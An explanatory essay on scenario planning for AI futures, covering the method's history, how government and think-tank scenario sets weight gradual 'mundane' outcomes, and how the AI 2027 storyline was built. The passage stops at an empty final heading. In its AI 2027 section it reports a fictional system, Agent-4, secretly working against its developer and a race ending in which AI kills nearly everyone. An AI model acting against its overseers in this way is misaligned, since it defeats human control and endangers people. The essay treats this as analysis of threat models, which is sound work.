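# Scenario planning for AI futures: how utopian, dystopian and mundane outcomes are compared

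## Scenarios, forecasts and what counts as a mundane outcome

Scenario planning prepares for the future without relying on a single prediction. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how events could unfold and then examine how their strategy would fare in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military began using the method in the 1950s, and that the oil company Royal Dutch Shell introduced it to business in the 1970s. Its use for AI is recent. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies; 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

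Much writing about the future of AI concentrates on two outcomes, one in which AI makes life radically better for most people and one in which it leads to catastrophe, extinction or lasting oppression. A less dramatic possibility is that AI spreads through existing economies and institutions at a pace they can absorb. Critics often complain that this mundane outcome gets too little weight. To judge that complaint, readers need to know what someone claims by presenting a scenario, what makes an outcome mundane, and what "weight" means.

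### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen, and anyone can check it later. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, cites an example from the summer of 1981, when the median forecast of five prominent US forecasters was that national output would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It fell by 1.8 per cent. He thought forecasters are often roughly right because the world often stays much the same, so people come to rely on them and get caught out by the large shifts that matter most.

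A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, offered as plausible. Analysts don't judge it simply by whether it comes true, because a scenario in which the price of oil triples may be worth writing even if the price never does. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) lists four criteria for a single scenario, none of them likelihood: it can happen, its parts are consistent, it bears on the decision at hand, and it challenges what the organisation conventionally expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure rather than vary one base case.

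Writers use the word "scenario" in different ways, however. One typology that Barnett and colleagues describe includes "predictive" scenarios about what will happen, alongside explorative ones about what can happen and normative ones about how to reach a target. Readers therefore have to check which kind an author means.

Futurists have long distinguished possible, probable and preferable futures, as Voros (2017) recounts in *The Futures Cone, use and history*. Voros's own scheme makes finer distinctions. A possible future might happen given knowledge that nobody has yet; Davies (2023), setting out Voros's terms, gives the example of warp drive. A plausible future could happen on our current understanding of physical laws and social processes. A probable future is likely to happen, usually based on current trends. The slides of Voros (2012) also include a "projected" future, the default extrapolation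 of business as usual, and keep preferable futures separate because they express a value judgement. Futures can move between these classes. Utrecht University's *Around the future in eighty worlds* repeats Voros's example of the Moon landing, which was first considered preposterous, then possible, then plausible and finally projected.

People arguing about AI often treat plausible outcomes as probable. An author who shows that every step towards a machine takeover could happen has established that a takeover is plausible, but the reader still does not know whether its probability is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. People can make the same mistake with scenarios of gradual change, because a future that resembles the present feels likely even before anyone has given a reason to expect it.

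### How the method developed

Herman Kahn joined RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*. He studied nuclear war between great powers, which nobody had ever fought, so he had no real cases to draw on. Instead, he wrote hypothetical sequences of events in enough detail that the analyst had to say who would do what next, and where a different choice would change the course of events.

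Kahn, who founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, answered two objections to scenarios in its text *The use of scenarios*. Some critics said that only a paranoid mind could invent such plots. He replied that planners have a responsibility to dwell on the ways things go wrong. Others said that scenarios could stray far enough from reality to mislead. Kahn replied that nobody uses them to predict, and that critics cannot be sure how far a scenario departs from a future that has not happened yet. This last argument could be used to defend almost any scenario, and Kahn seems to have recognized the problem, since he also called plausibility "a great virtue". But he warned against considering only the most conventional or probable situations, because "we should expect to go on being surprised".

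Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company and later at the group's headquarters, adapted Kahn's approach to business. At the time, Shell planned six years ahead and assumed "more of the same". Wack's first attempt, for France in 1970, produced four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market. He judged them of little help because obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. A set of scenarios for the whole company fared no better with top management.

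Wack then added a way to separate real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges also knows that something extraordinary will happen about a week later at Benares, far downstream. In the oil market, his team compared each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend the revenue at home. No country had plenty of both. The exporters with the most oil therefore had little reason to pump as much as the importing countries were counting on, and a supply squeeze looked almost inevitable.

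In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. In the first, supply broke down around 1975. The second set out what would have to be true for business as usual to continue. One scenario in it required three miracles: big discoveries in all the oil provinces at once, producers content to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. In another, the world muddled through, which Wack could not rationally justify but kept because the worst outcome does not always happen. The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, well before the scenarios' date of around 1975.

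How much the scenarios helped Shell is less clear than the legend suggests. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, though he thought a revised set in 1973, which made the disruption itself the baseline, did better. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) goes further, saying that Shell ignored the initial scenarios because the planners had involved too few top leaders. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, is more sceptical and treats the story as partly myth. Scenario planning does not remove the interests of the people who write the scenarios, and the history argues that Shell also used its scenarios to influence governments and the public while OPEC, the exporters' organisation, was contesting the position of the oil companies.

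The Shell case, which made scenario planning well known, is awkward for the debate about AI because Shell's managers had given the ordinary future too much weight. Wack thought that the "surprise-free" scenario rarely comes to pass, and he included one mainly so that managers would recognise their own outlook among the scenarios and not reject the others out of hand.

Peter Schwartz carried the technique from Shell to other companies through the Global Business Network, a consultancy that he and Wack helped to found in 1988. In *The Art of the Long View*, first published in 1991, Schwartz (1996) presents scenarios as stories, arguing that figures alone miss people's hopes and fears. He also uses the name "Official Future" for the outcome that an organisation treats as most likely and plans for, according to a review in The Systems Thinker. His book helped to popularise a matrix method, which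 typically produces four scenarios by crossing two critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly and whose direction is unknown. This method is close to the French exercise that had disappointed Wack. It nevertheless became the default, and *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) complained that most practitioners did not know of the two dozen or so other techniques.

Paul Schoemaker's 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends combining basic trends with uncertainties as a remedy for two psychological biases, overconfidence and tunnel vision. It opens with Newton Baker, the US Secretary of War, who was so sure that aircraft could not sink battleships that he offered to stand on the bridge of one while a general tried to bomb it. The evidence that scenario work cures such biases is mixed, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues.

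### Two scales

AI futures are better compared on two scales, one for how much changes and one for how good the result is. People tend to combine the two into a single line, with utopia at one end, dystopia at the other and the mundane outcome in the middle.

| How much changes | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Little: AI stalls near its present uses | Some convenience at work and at home | Wasted investment, more fraud and spam |
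| Possibly a great deal, at a pace institutions can absorb (mundane) | Incomes and medicine improve over decades | Some trades lose their livelihood, surveillance becomes routine |
| More than institutions can absorb | Utopian: life becomes radically better for most people | Dystopian: catastrophe, extinction or lasting oppression |

A mundane outcome can include very large change. Cars reshaped cities, created industries and killed a great many people, and societies dealt with them through licences, insurance, traffic law and roads, mostly by extending institutions they already had. Speed matters as much as size, since a change that a labour market can absorb over forty years might overwhelm it if it happened in two years.

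"Mundane" also doesn't mean halfway between good and bad. A survey that runs from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" with "neutral" in the middle measures only how good or bad the outcome is. A respondent who ticks "neutral" may be imagining a world without much AI or a violent upheaval whose gains and losses cancel out. The rows can also overlap. A slow slide into lasting oppression, in which existing institutions absorb each step, would have a mundane pace but a dystopian result.

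The closest thing to a mundane outcome in the current literature is the argument by two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a "normal technology". But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that "normal" does not mean predictable, or mundane in the usual sense of needing no special response. Their examples mostly show that AI's effects are hard to predict. The spread of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation by AI that many had thought imminent had not materialised when they wrote. They also recall a 2021 essay about the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-authored the scenario AI 2027. The essay was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. A gradual outcome is still possible despite such surprises, because institutions can absorb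 changes that nobody foresaw, though they will have to improvise.

Four terms describe developments that affect how far the world moves up the first scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, although definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so each improvement may help produce the next. Many expect superintelligence to arrive quickly by this route. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to routine use across an economy, and those who expect a gradual outcome argue that it is slow.

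AGI does not rule out a mundane outcome, because a system could match most workers years before hospitals, courts and firms reorganise around it. Superintelligence is much harder to reconcile with a mundane outcome, though Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems and would remain even if the systems could improve themselves.

### Three senses of "underweighted"

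Someone who says the mundane outcome is underweighted may mean that people give it too little attention, underestimate its probability or prepare for it too little. Evidence for one of these claims may tell us nothing about the others.

The claim about attention is that people discuss gradual outcomes less than they should. Narayanan and Kapoor make this type of claim when they write that the superintelligence worldview "currently dominates the discourse". One could test it by taking a defined set of news stories, papers or scenarios and recording what share describes each kind of future. An earlier example comes from RAND, Kahn's old employer. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a highly unlikely way for a war to begin. But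 a lopsided count does not by itself show an error. That also requires a standard for the right share, and probability alone cannot set it, because a planner may reasonably spend most of their time on an unlikely disaster.

Underweighting in probability means that people assign gradual outcomes a lower chance than the evidence supports. Testing for it requires stated probabilities, questions precise enough to resolve, and a comparison with what then happens. For outcomes decades away, the best substitutes are the same forecasters' record on nearer questions and the speed at which earlier technologies spread. Psychology doesn't firmly establish which way people are likely to err. Schoemaker's endnotes list reasons why people predict too little change from the status quo: they anchor on the present, struggle to weigh unfamiliar scenarios, and set their ranges too narrowly. These biases would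 suggest that people give continuity too much weight, but could also lead them to neglect the more disruptive mundane outcomes, which are themselves far from the status quo. The next endnote cites S. P. Schnaars's book, subtitled *Forecasting and the Myth of Rapid Technological Change*, on the opposite mistake of predicting too much change.

Preparation consists of the budgets, staff, statutes, retraining schemes and contingency plans that governments, firms and other bodies have put in place. Assessing it means listing what a gradual outcome would require, checking how much of that exists, and asking what additional money or effort spent on preparing for that outcome would achieve compared with its use against catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice concerns preparation. They want more effort at the stage when organisations deploy AI, and more resilience, meaning the ability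 to adapt to effects that nobody foresaw. Attention does not always lead to preparation. Shell's managers sat through unusually long meetings on the 1972 scenarios and appreciated them, but at least two-thirds of the decision centres still failed to prepare.

A forecaster can, without contradiction, give the gradual path a 70 per cent chance and want most of the safety budget spent on preventing catastrophe, because a catastrophe would cause much larger losses. Society might also be fairly well prepared for a gradual future that almost nobody discusses, if the courts, regulators and labour ministries that already deal with ordinary change can handle it.

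In late 2026, the measured capabilities of AI systems are rising fast, while use across firms is rising more slowly. People who expect a mundane outcome attribute this gap to the usual time new technology takes to spread, while those who expect an upheaval think better systems will soon close it. The gap alone is not enough evidence to tell which group is right.

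## How a set of AI scenarios is built

A scenario set describes several futures side by side, unlike a single storyline such as AI 2027. Its builders choose the futures before they write any stories, and this choice largely determines how much attention a mundane outcome gets. The British government, the OECD, the World Economic Forum and several think tanks have published such sets for AI. Most builders follow similar steps but combine uncertainties in different ways.

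### From a decision to a set of stories

Scenario builders start with a decision that someone has to make. A labour ministry, for example, might need to settle how much retraining to fund before 2030, and the builders would use that question to work out how far ahead to look and which facts about AI matter. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a broader purpose, since officials in any British department can use it to test a policy. It updates *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office put together quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published in April 2025.

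The builders then list the forces that could shape the outcome. For the 2023 set, the office consulted more than 70 experts and identified 27 uncertain factors. It treated some other developments as fairly certain, such as further gains in AI capability over the next few years, and assumed them in every scenario. Wack did much the same with his predetermined elements at Shell.

Scenario builders rank the uncertain factors by how much each would change the outcome and how hard it is to foresee. Those that score highly on both become the critical uncertainties. The office sorted its 27 factors into five groups: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. In 2026 it added a sixth by separating job losses from the use of AI, because firms can use AI widely without dismissing many people.

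Ranking the factors can exclude a mundane outcome before anyone has discussed it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, began with 25 factors and kept nine. It wanted factors that would alter major decisions and did not depend heavily on one another. It left out rapid uptake of AI, defined as more than a billion people using it every week, reasoning that uptake depends largely on what the systems can do and how developers compete. It also left out job losses, reasoning that they depend largely on how autonomously the systems work.

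People who expect a mundane outcome dispute this reasoning because they think institutions change slowly however good the systems become. Without a separate factor for uptake, scenario builders will struggle to describe a future in which capability rises quickly but use does not. The Centre's definition would not have captured the difference anyway, because it counts users, not how much they rely on AI. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, yet only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026.

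The builders write the narratives after they have combined the uncertainties and checked the results. The Centre wrote its scenarios year by year, and some share an opening until an event separates them. It asked 20 outside experts to comment. It had first assumed that an arms race between states would lead to acute conflict, but the comments persuaded it that a long standoff was also possible, so the finished scenario has both endings.

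The last step is to name early signs of which scenario the world is moving towards. The British office leaves much of this to the scenarios' users, who are supposed to ask what they would need to measure. One obvious measure is the share of firms using AI. In Augmented Growth, one of the 2026 scenarios, about half of businesses have adopted AI by 2030, while in another, Slow Burn, only a small proportion have integrated it successfully. Annual surveys could show which scenario is closer, provided they distinguish a firm that has reorganised its work from one where a few people use a chatbot. Even in British firms that use AI, fewer than a third of employees use it.

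### Four ways to combine the uncertainties

The simplest method is the two-axis grid that Schwartz helped to popularise, in which each critical uncertainty has two opposite states. The World Economic Forum used such a grid for its four futures for jobs in 2030, published in January 2026. One axis is whether AI advances exponentially or incrementally, and the other is whether workers are widely prepared for it. A grid is easy to remember and use in a workshop, but anything not on an axis, such as who controls the AI systems, can vary only in the details of the stories.

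General morphological analysis can handle more factors. Builders draw up a table with a column for each factor and list the factor's possible states underneath. A scenario takes one state from every column. Five factors with three states each give 3^5 = 243 combinations, far too many to write up, so builders check which pairs of states can occur together. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of states, so this takes 90 judgments. If the builders decide that AI with very limited abilities could not cause mass unemployment, they can strike out every combination that contains both states. With three other factors free to vary, that one judgment removes 3^3 = 27 combinations. More judgments of this kind reduce the number of combinations until the builders can group those that remain or select a handful of them.

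The British office used this method in 2023 with two extreme states for each of its five uncertainties, which gave 2^5 = 32 combinations. Checking the states against one another cut these to 13, and experts then voted to help choose the five they found most varied and interesting. The Centre for Future Generations treated its nine factors as yes-or-no questions, so it started with 512 combinations and ended with about ten groups.

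The consistency check depends on the builders' theories about AI. One of the Centre's rules excludes an arms race unless AI systems can automate much of AI research, because governments would otherwise be unlikely to make AI a national security priority. Another excludes futures with neither automated research nor a reliable way to align advanced AI, meaning to make it share its developers' goals, because alignment matters less if AI never becomes very capable. Half of the 512 combinations are slower futures, which lack automated research. If the builders applied both rules strictly, they would remove three quarters of these and none of the rest, so slower futures would shrink from half of the table to a fifth. This drop wouldn't mean that slower futures are less likely, since many of the lost combinations would have described nearly the same future.

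The Centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, circulate without large-scale misuse. It wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable and considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely.

Jim Dator, a futurist at the University of Hawaii, offered a way to avoid such choices by sorting images of the future into four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. In a disciplined future, society accepts limits to protect something it values, while in a transformed one, technology or a change of outlook remakes human life. Planners using his scheme write one story of each type. A set for AI might include steady growth with better tools, a breakdown after AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, strict licensing that keeps people in charge of most work, and the arrival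 of superintelligence. The mundane outcome belongs mostly under continued growth, although slow adoption under strict licensing would also be mundane.

Planners using Dator's scheme can't leave out the ordinary future just because it bores them. But its types are fixed in advance, so they may not suit the decision being made. A gradual path that raises most people's incomes and one that ruins several trades may call for very different policies, yet both could count as continued growth, which has only one place in the set.

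A tree of questions can divide some futures more finely than others. In "Five Worlds of AI" (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak first ask whether progress in AI fizzles out. If it does not, they ask whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, and then whether the result is good or bad. The five endings are AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. Futurama comes closest to a good mundane outcome, because in it AI changes the world about as much as earlier technological revolutions did.

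*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), a blog post from November, has a larger tree with six questions and ten endings. Borretti labels one ending, "Enduring Complementarity", the mundane future. In it, AI remains worse than people at some things, so it complements their work. Some people lose their jobs, but there is no mass unemployment, and many move into managing or dealing with other people. Workers lose some bargaining power, though most are fine. This ending requires answering no to two questions, whether AI ever becomes superintelligent and whether lesser systems automate almost all jobs.

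The number of endings on a branch depends on how many distinctions the author drew there and does not measure the branch's likelihood. Six of Borretti's ten endings follow the arrival of superintelligence, because he then asks whether it is aligned, to whom or to what, and how many such systems there are. Two more, a catastrophe through misuse and a ban on advanced AI, branch off before the question of superintelligence. Suppose we set those two aside and assume a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence and, if it does not arrive, a 50 per cent chance of full automation. Enduring Complementarity then has a 25 per cent chance, although it is one of eight remaining endings.

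### The British government's two sets

The Government Office for Science's 2023 set of five scenarios had one clear candidate for a mundane outcome, called AI Disappoints. In it, AI keeps making mistakes where accuracy matters, investors turn to fusion and quantum computing, and most jobs hardly change. The other four covered unpredictable open systems, automation that provokes a public backlash, a "Wild West" of many systems with widespread misuse, and very capable AI that nobody can fully evaluate. The office deliberately left out any largely benign scenario.

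The office also tested the scenarios on the public, in workshops with 32 people in three places. Participants preferred AI Disappoints. One said that the other scenarios were gloomier, and that in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They disagreed about whether it was plausible. Some remembered earlier technologies that had failed to live up to the hype, while others expected society to keep pursuing the next big thing. The office acknowledged that the exercise was small and rushed. Participants were also choosing among five futures designed to cause problems. Their preference shows that they feared the alternatives more than wasted investment, but we can infer little from it about how they would view a gradual future in which AI works well.

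The 2026 set fills some of that gap. The Government Office for Science sorts five scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties and compares the pace of AI adoption with that of earlier technologies.

| Scenario | Capability score | Pace of adoption | Effect on jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Like electrification in the early 20th century | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles |
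| Open Frontier | 1 | Like the internet in the early 21st century | Significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Like smartphones in the 2010s | Stable unemployment and many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | Unprecedented | Unemployment at recession levels |
| Take-Off | 5 | Unprecedented | Unemployment above recession levels |

Slow Burn and Augmented Growth are both mundane in the sense that institutions can absorb the change. Open Frontier is a borderline case because AI spreads at a familiar pace, but criminals and hostile states use freely available models for frequent attacks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system.

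AI advances in both mundane scenarios. Slow Burn has a capability score of 1, which still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Economic growth barely improves, though, because the market for AI companies falls in 2028 and worries about liability and reliability keep firms from giving AI much autonomy. In Augmented Growth, AI is much more capable and can do most of what a remote worker does. People still take part in most tasks, partly because of law and custom and partly because computing power is scarce. Real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s, but workers lose some of their skills, and many struggle when the systems fail.

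The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. To make room, it merged one of the 2023 scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, into Take-Off. The old scenario had the highest score for capability but only 2 for use, because its powerful systems came with accidents and misuse. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score above 1 scores at least 4 for adoption. No scenario now combines powerful AI with slow adoption, although that combination best fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology.

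The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more, and warns that organisations, laws and culture could prevent this. It also cautions that shortages of energy or computing power could constrain AI in many futures, and that the set concentrates more on technology and politics than on matters such as loneliness or the quality of jobs. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn, for instance, scores 3 for access to AI in its narrative but 2 in an annex.

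Officials can also drop a mundane scenario when they apply the set. In a case study the office includes, the Department of Health and Social Care started from high capability because it cared most about how the health system would deploy advanced AI. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, then extended each towards more extreme conditions. This selection still included one gradual future but left out Slow Burn. A department that expects AI to ease its staff's workload would also want to know what happens if that help comes late, and Slow Burn was the scenario best suited to that question.

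### Gradual futures in three other sets

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in the pace of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each future is defined by scores on nine scales for abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 is roughly human level, and the best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. If progress stalls, all nine scores stay where they were. Each future also has two variants with a different mix of abilities. "Simple AI Agents", for example, keeps the scores of the stalled future but raises the one for monitoring one's own reasoning from 2 to 3.

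Hobbs and colleagues support their scenarios with historical parallels and arguments. They illustrate the stall scenario with passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag made higher speeds impractical. They also give an argument against a stall, which is that researchers will probably find at least some better algorithms by 2030. They give no probabilities and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four trajectories.

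The mundane outcome doesn't match any single scenario in this set, because the scenarios mainly describe what AI can do and largely leave open how society uses it. A gradual, mundane future would be more likely if AI progress stalled, but it could also happen if progress slowed. It might happen even if progress continued, although AI would then do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. Much would depend on how quickly firms and public services changed.

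Another problem with treating "Progress Stalls" as the mundane scenario is that one of its estimates is already out of date. It assumes that in mid-2030 AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take an expert about four hours. The Government Office for Science cites measurements that had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. These measurements cover a narrow kind of task, and progress could still stall at a higher level. AI could also spread gradually through the economy without a stall, so the scenario's failure on one measure is weak evidence against a mundane outcome.

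The same difficulty affects the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*. Its five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. The clearest mundane outcome is "A bright winter", one of the endings of Plateau. In it, a leading company trains a model with five times more computing power than any earlier public model and gets only modest gains. AI shares plunge and many start-ups fold. Where the law allows it, doctors use AI for diagnosis and learn to cross-check its recommendations. Open-source alternatives keep prices low, and the slower pace gives most people time to adapt. By 2029, AI is widely seen as one tool among many.

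This ending is unusually appealing for a mundane scenario, but it depends on a plateau that begins before the end of 2026 and a shortage of investment. The British office reports that outside funding for AI companies instead grew by more than 200 per cent in 2025. Big AI arguably contains another gradual path, since agents still need human oversight and productivity rises. But a few companies gain so much control that other institutions may be unable to cope, so only one of the ten endings is clearly mundane.

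The Centre's summary makes the mundane outcome look even weaker. It says that scenarios without disruption are unlikely and that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", even though the Centre chose not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios. The statement is reasonable if business as usual means that AI changes very little. But it doesn't rule out gradual change, because existing systems could spread and disrupt many jobs slowly enough for people to adapt.

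The World Economic Forum's grid gives gradual change much more space, with incremental AI progress in two of its four scenarios. In the Co-Pilot Economy, workers are prepared and AI mostly assists them, while in Stalled Progress, a lack of skills holds back the gains. The other two, Supercharged Progress and the Age of Displacement, combine exponential progress with a prepared and an unprepared workforce, respectively. Gradual change gets half the scenarios because the grid splits the pace of AI progress in two, and it would get the same share whether its probability were 10 per cent or 90. The grid also leaves out a future in which AI advances exponentially but employers are slow to use it.

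### Corners, middles and the purpose of a set

Critics say that grids push scenarios to extremes. This is true of a plain two-axis grid, where every scenario must take an extreme on both axes. Methods with more factors can also start from extremes. In 2023 the Government Office for Science used two states for each uncertainty, which it called "unrealistically binary". It did this to reach a manageable number of scenarios and planned to bring back the complexity afterwards.

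The office's published scores lean towards the extremes, though only slightly in the newer set. The 2023 set has 25 scores on a five-point scale, of which 13 are a 1 or a 5 and four are a 3. An even spread would put ten at the ends and five in the middle. In the narratives of the 2026 set, 14 of 30 scores are at the ends and seven are in the middle, compared with 12 and six for an even spread. No scenario in either set takes an extreme on every uncertainty, and the ends of the scales are less extreme than they look, as the capability score for Slow Burn shows. For scenarios built with more than a simple grid, this is fairly weak support for the claim.

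The British set of 2026 has a middle trajectory, in which progress in AI continues. Planners are commonly said to avoid a middle scenario because readers will adopt it as the forecast. That worry makes sense for a set with high, medium and low cases, where the medium case looks like the planner's best guess. The British trajectory contains two scenarios with similar capability and opposite effects on employment, which makes it harder to mistake either one for the official view. The OECD's four trajectories have no exact midpoint, though one continues current progress.

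The builders give other reasons for leaving out calm futures. The British office wanted its 2023 scenarios to make officials uncomfortable and depart from business as usual, and the Centre for Future Generations preferred futures that raised harder policy questions. Some planners may leave out calm futures for fear that readers would settle on the middle, but there is little evidence of this in these sets.

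The best defence of a lopsided set of scenarios is that it is meant to stretch people's thinking. Fire drills are useful even though fires are rare, and an organisation that already expects gradual change may learn little from a scenario that confirms its plans. On this view, it is acceptable to include only one mundane scenario in five. If the set gives no likelihoods, that proportion does not imply a 20 per cent probability, though some readers will take it as a hint.

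This answers the charge that such sets underestimate the probability of a mundane outcome. It is a less convincing answer to concerns about attention and preparation, because officials base their discussions and plans on the scenarios they receive. A gradual future can also stretch their thinking. Many departments have probably never worked out what they would do if AI made most of their clerical tasks cheaper over fifteen years while courts, unions and old computer systems kept changing the timetable. Considering that future would show which policies work only if AI arrives quickly.

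Another problem with both British sets is that they leave out new action by the British government. The omission lets officials add their own policies and see what difference they make, but it also removes one of the main ways a country adapts to a new technology. A scenario of the motor age without licences or traffic law would have looked much more alarming than what happened. The office wrote in 2023 that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030. Officials who want to judge how well Britain could cope therefore need to add the government's response before they compare the scenarios.

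## How a single detailed storyline is built and checked

A storyline scenario follows one path closely, with dates, figures and specific decisions. The best-known storyline about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo had founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel to his 2021 essay.

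### Writing forward from the present

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. The writers then scrapped that draft and wrote the whole scenario again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier.

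People who build a set of scenarios usually choose where each future ends up and then explain how the world got there. They could represent security by a score of 2. Authors who write a single storyline forward have to decide what each actor does next, given what has just happened. In *AI 2027*, for example, Chinese intelligence must decide whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one, because a theft would prompt OpenBrain to tighten its security.

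Two forecasts published with the story supply its most important dates. The timelines forecast estimates when AI will match the best human coders, and the takeoff forecast covers the steps from there to superintelligence.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
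| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best human's | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

For each step, the authors estimated how long people alone would need to make the required software improvements, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. If people would need four years for a step and AI made their research ten times faster, the step would take about five months. The dates therefore depend heavily on the assumed speed-up, which nobody could observe in 2025 because the systems did not yet exist.

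The forecasts shaped the plot less than this description may suggest. The story was almost final before METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published its first measurements of "time horizons" in March 2025. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given rate of success. METR's trend came too late to have produced the plot, though many readers assumed that the story simply extended it.

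The chapters for 2025 and 2026 mainly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They describe a fairly ordinary world in which AI agents bungle tasks and struggle to attract users. By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs and created others, junior programmers have trouble finding work, and slow procurement delays the Pentagon's use of AI. AI-driven research starts to push progress well above the old trends only in 2027, and the authors warn that their uncertainty grows substantially at that point. In the story, it takes one year to get from a system that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that outperforms everyone at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. Five years would still be quick, but it would give legislatures and employers time to respond that they don't have in the published version.

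### Two endings and one date

The story splits in October 2027. Researchers suspect that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts it down and builds systems that people can understand, and a small group ends up overseeing a superintelligence that obeys them.

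The authors finished the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Having two endings therefore doesn't imply that they are equally likely, and neither is a recommendation. Neither outcome is mundane, because by the time the story splits, existing institutions can no longer absorb the change.

*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and presents its story as a best guess, but also as one of many possible futures. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, while their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.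 By about the time of publication, that median had moved from 2027 to 2028. Lifland also acknowledges that a vague story is more likely to be true, but says a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

Writing forward can also make a story too fast. If each of four stages of development has a 40 per cent chance of taking three months, a 30 per cent chance of taking six and a 30 per cent chance of taking twelve, an author who always chooses the most likely duration will write a story that lasts one year. If the stages are independent, however, the most likely total is two years, the median is 27 months, and the chance that all four stages take only three months is about one in 40. Delays can be long, but no stage can take less than zero time, so adding up the most likely durations tends to underestimate the most likely total. *AI 2027* says that the year it calls most likely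 is the most likely date for AGI itself, so it may have avoided this mistake, though a reader cannot tell from the story alone.

The main limit of a storyline is that it can show how an ending might come about, but not how common that ending is among all the paths the world could take. More detail doesn't help, because each added event is one more thing that has to happen.

### Grading the story

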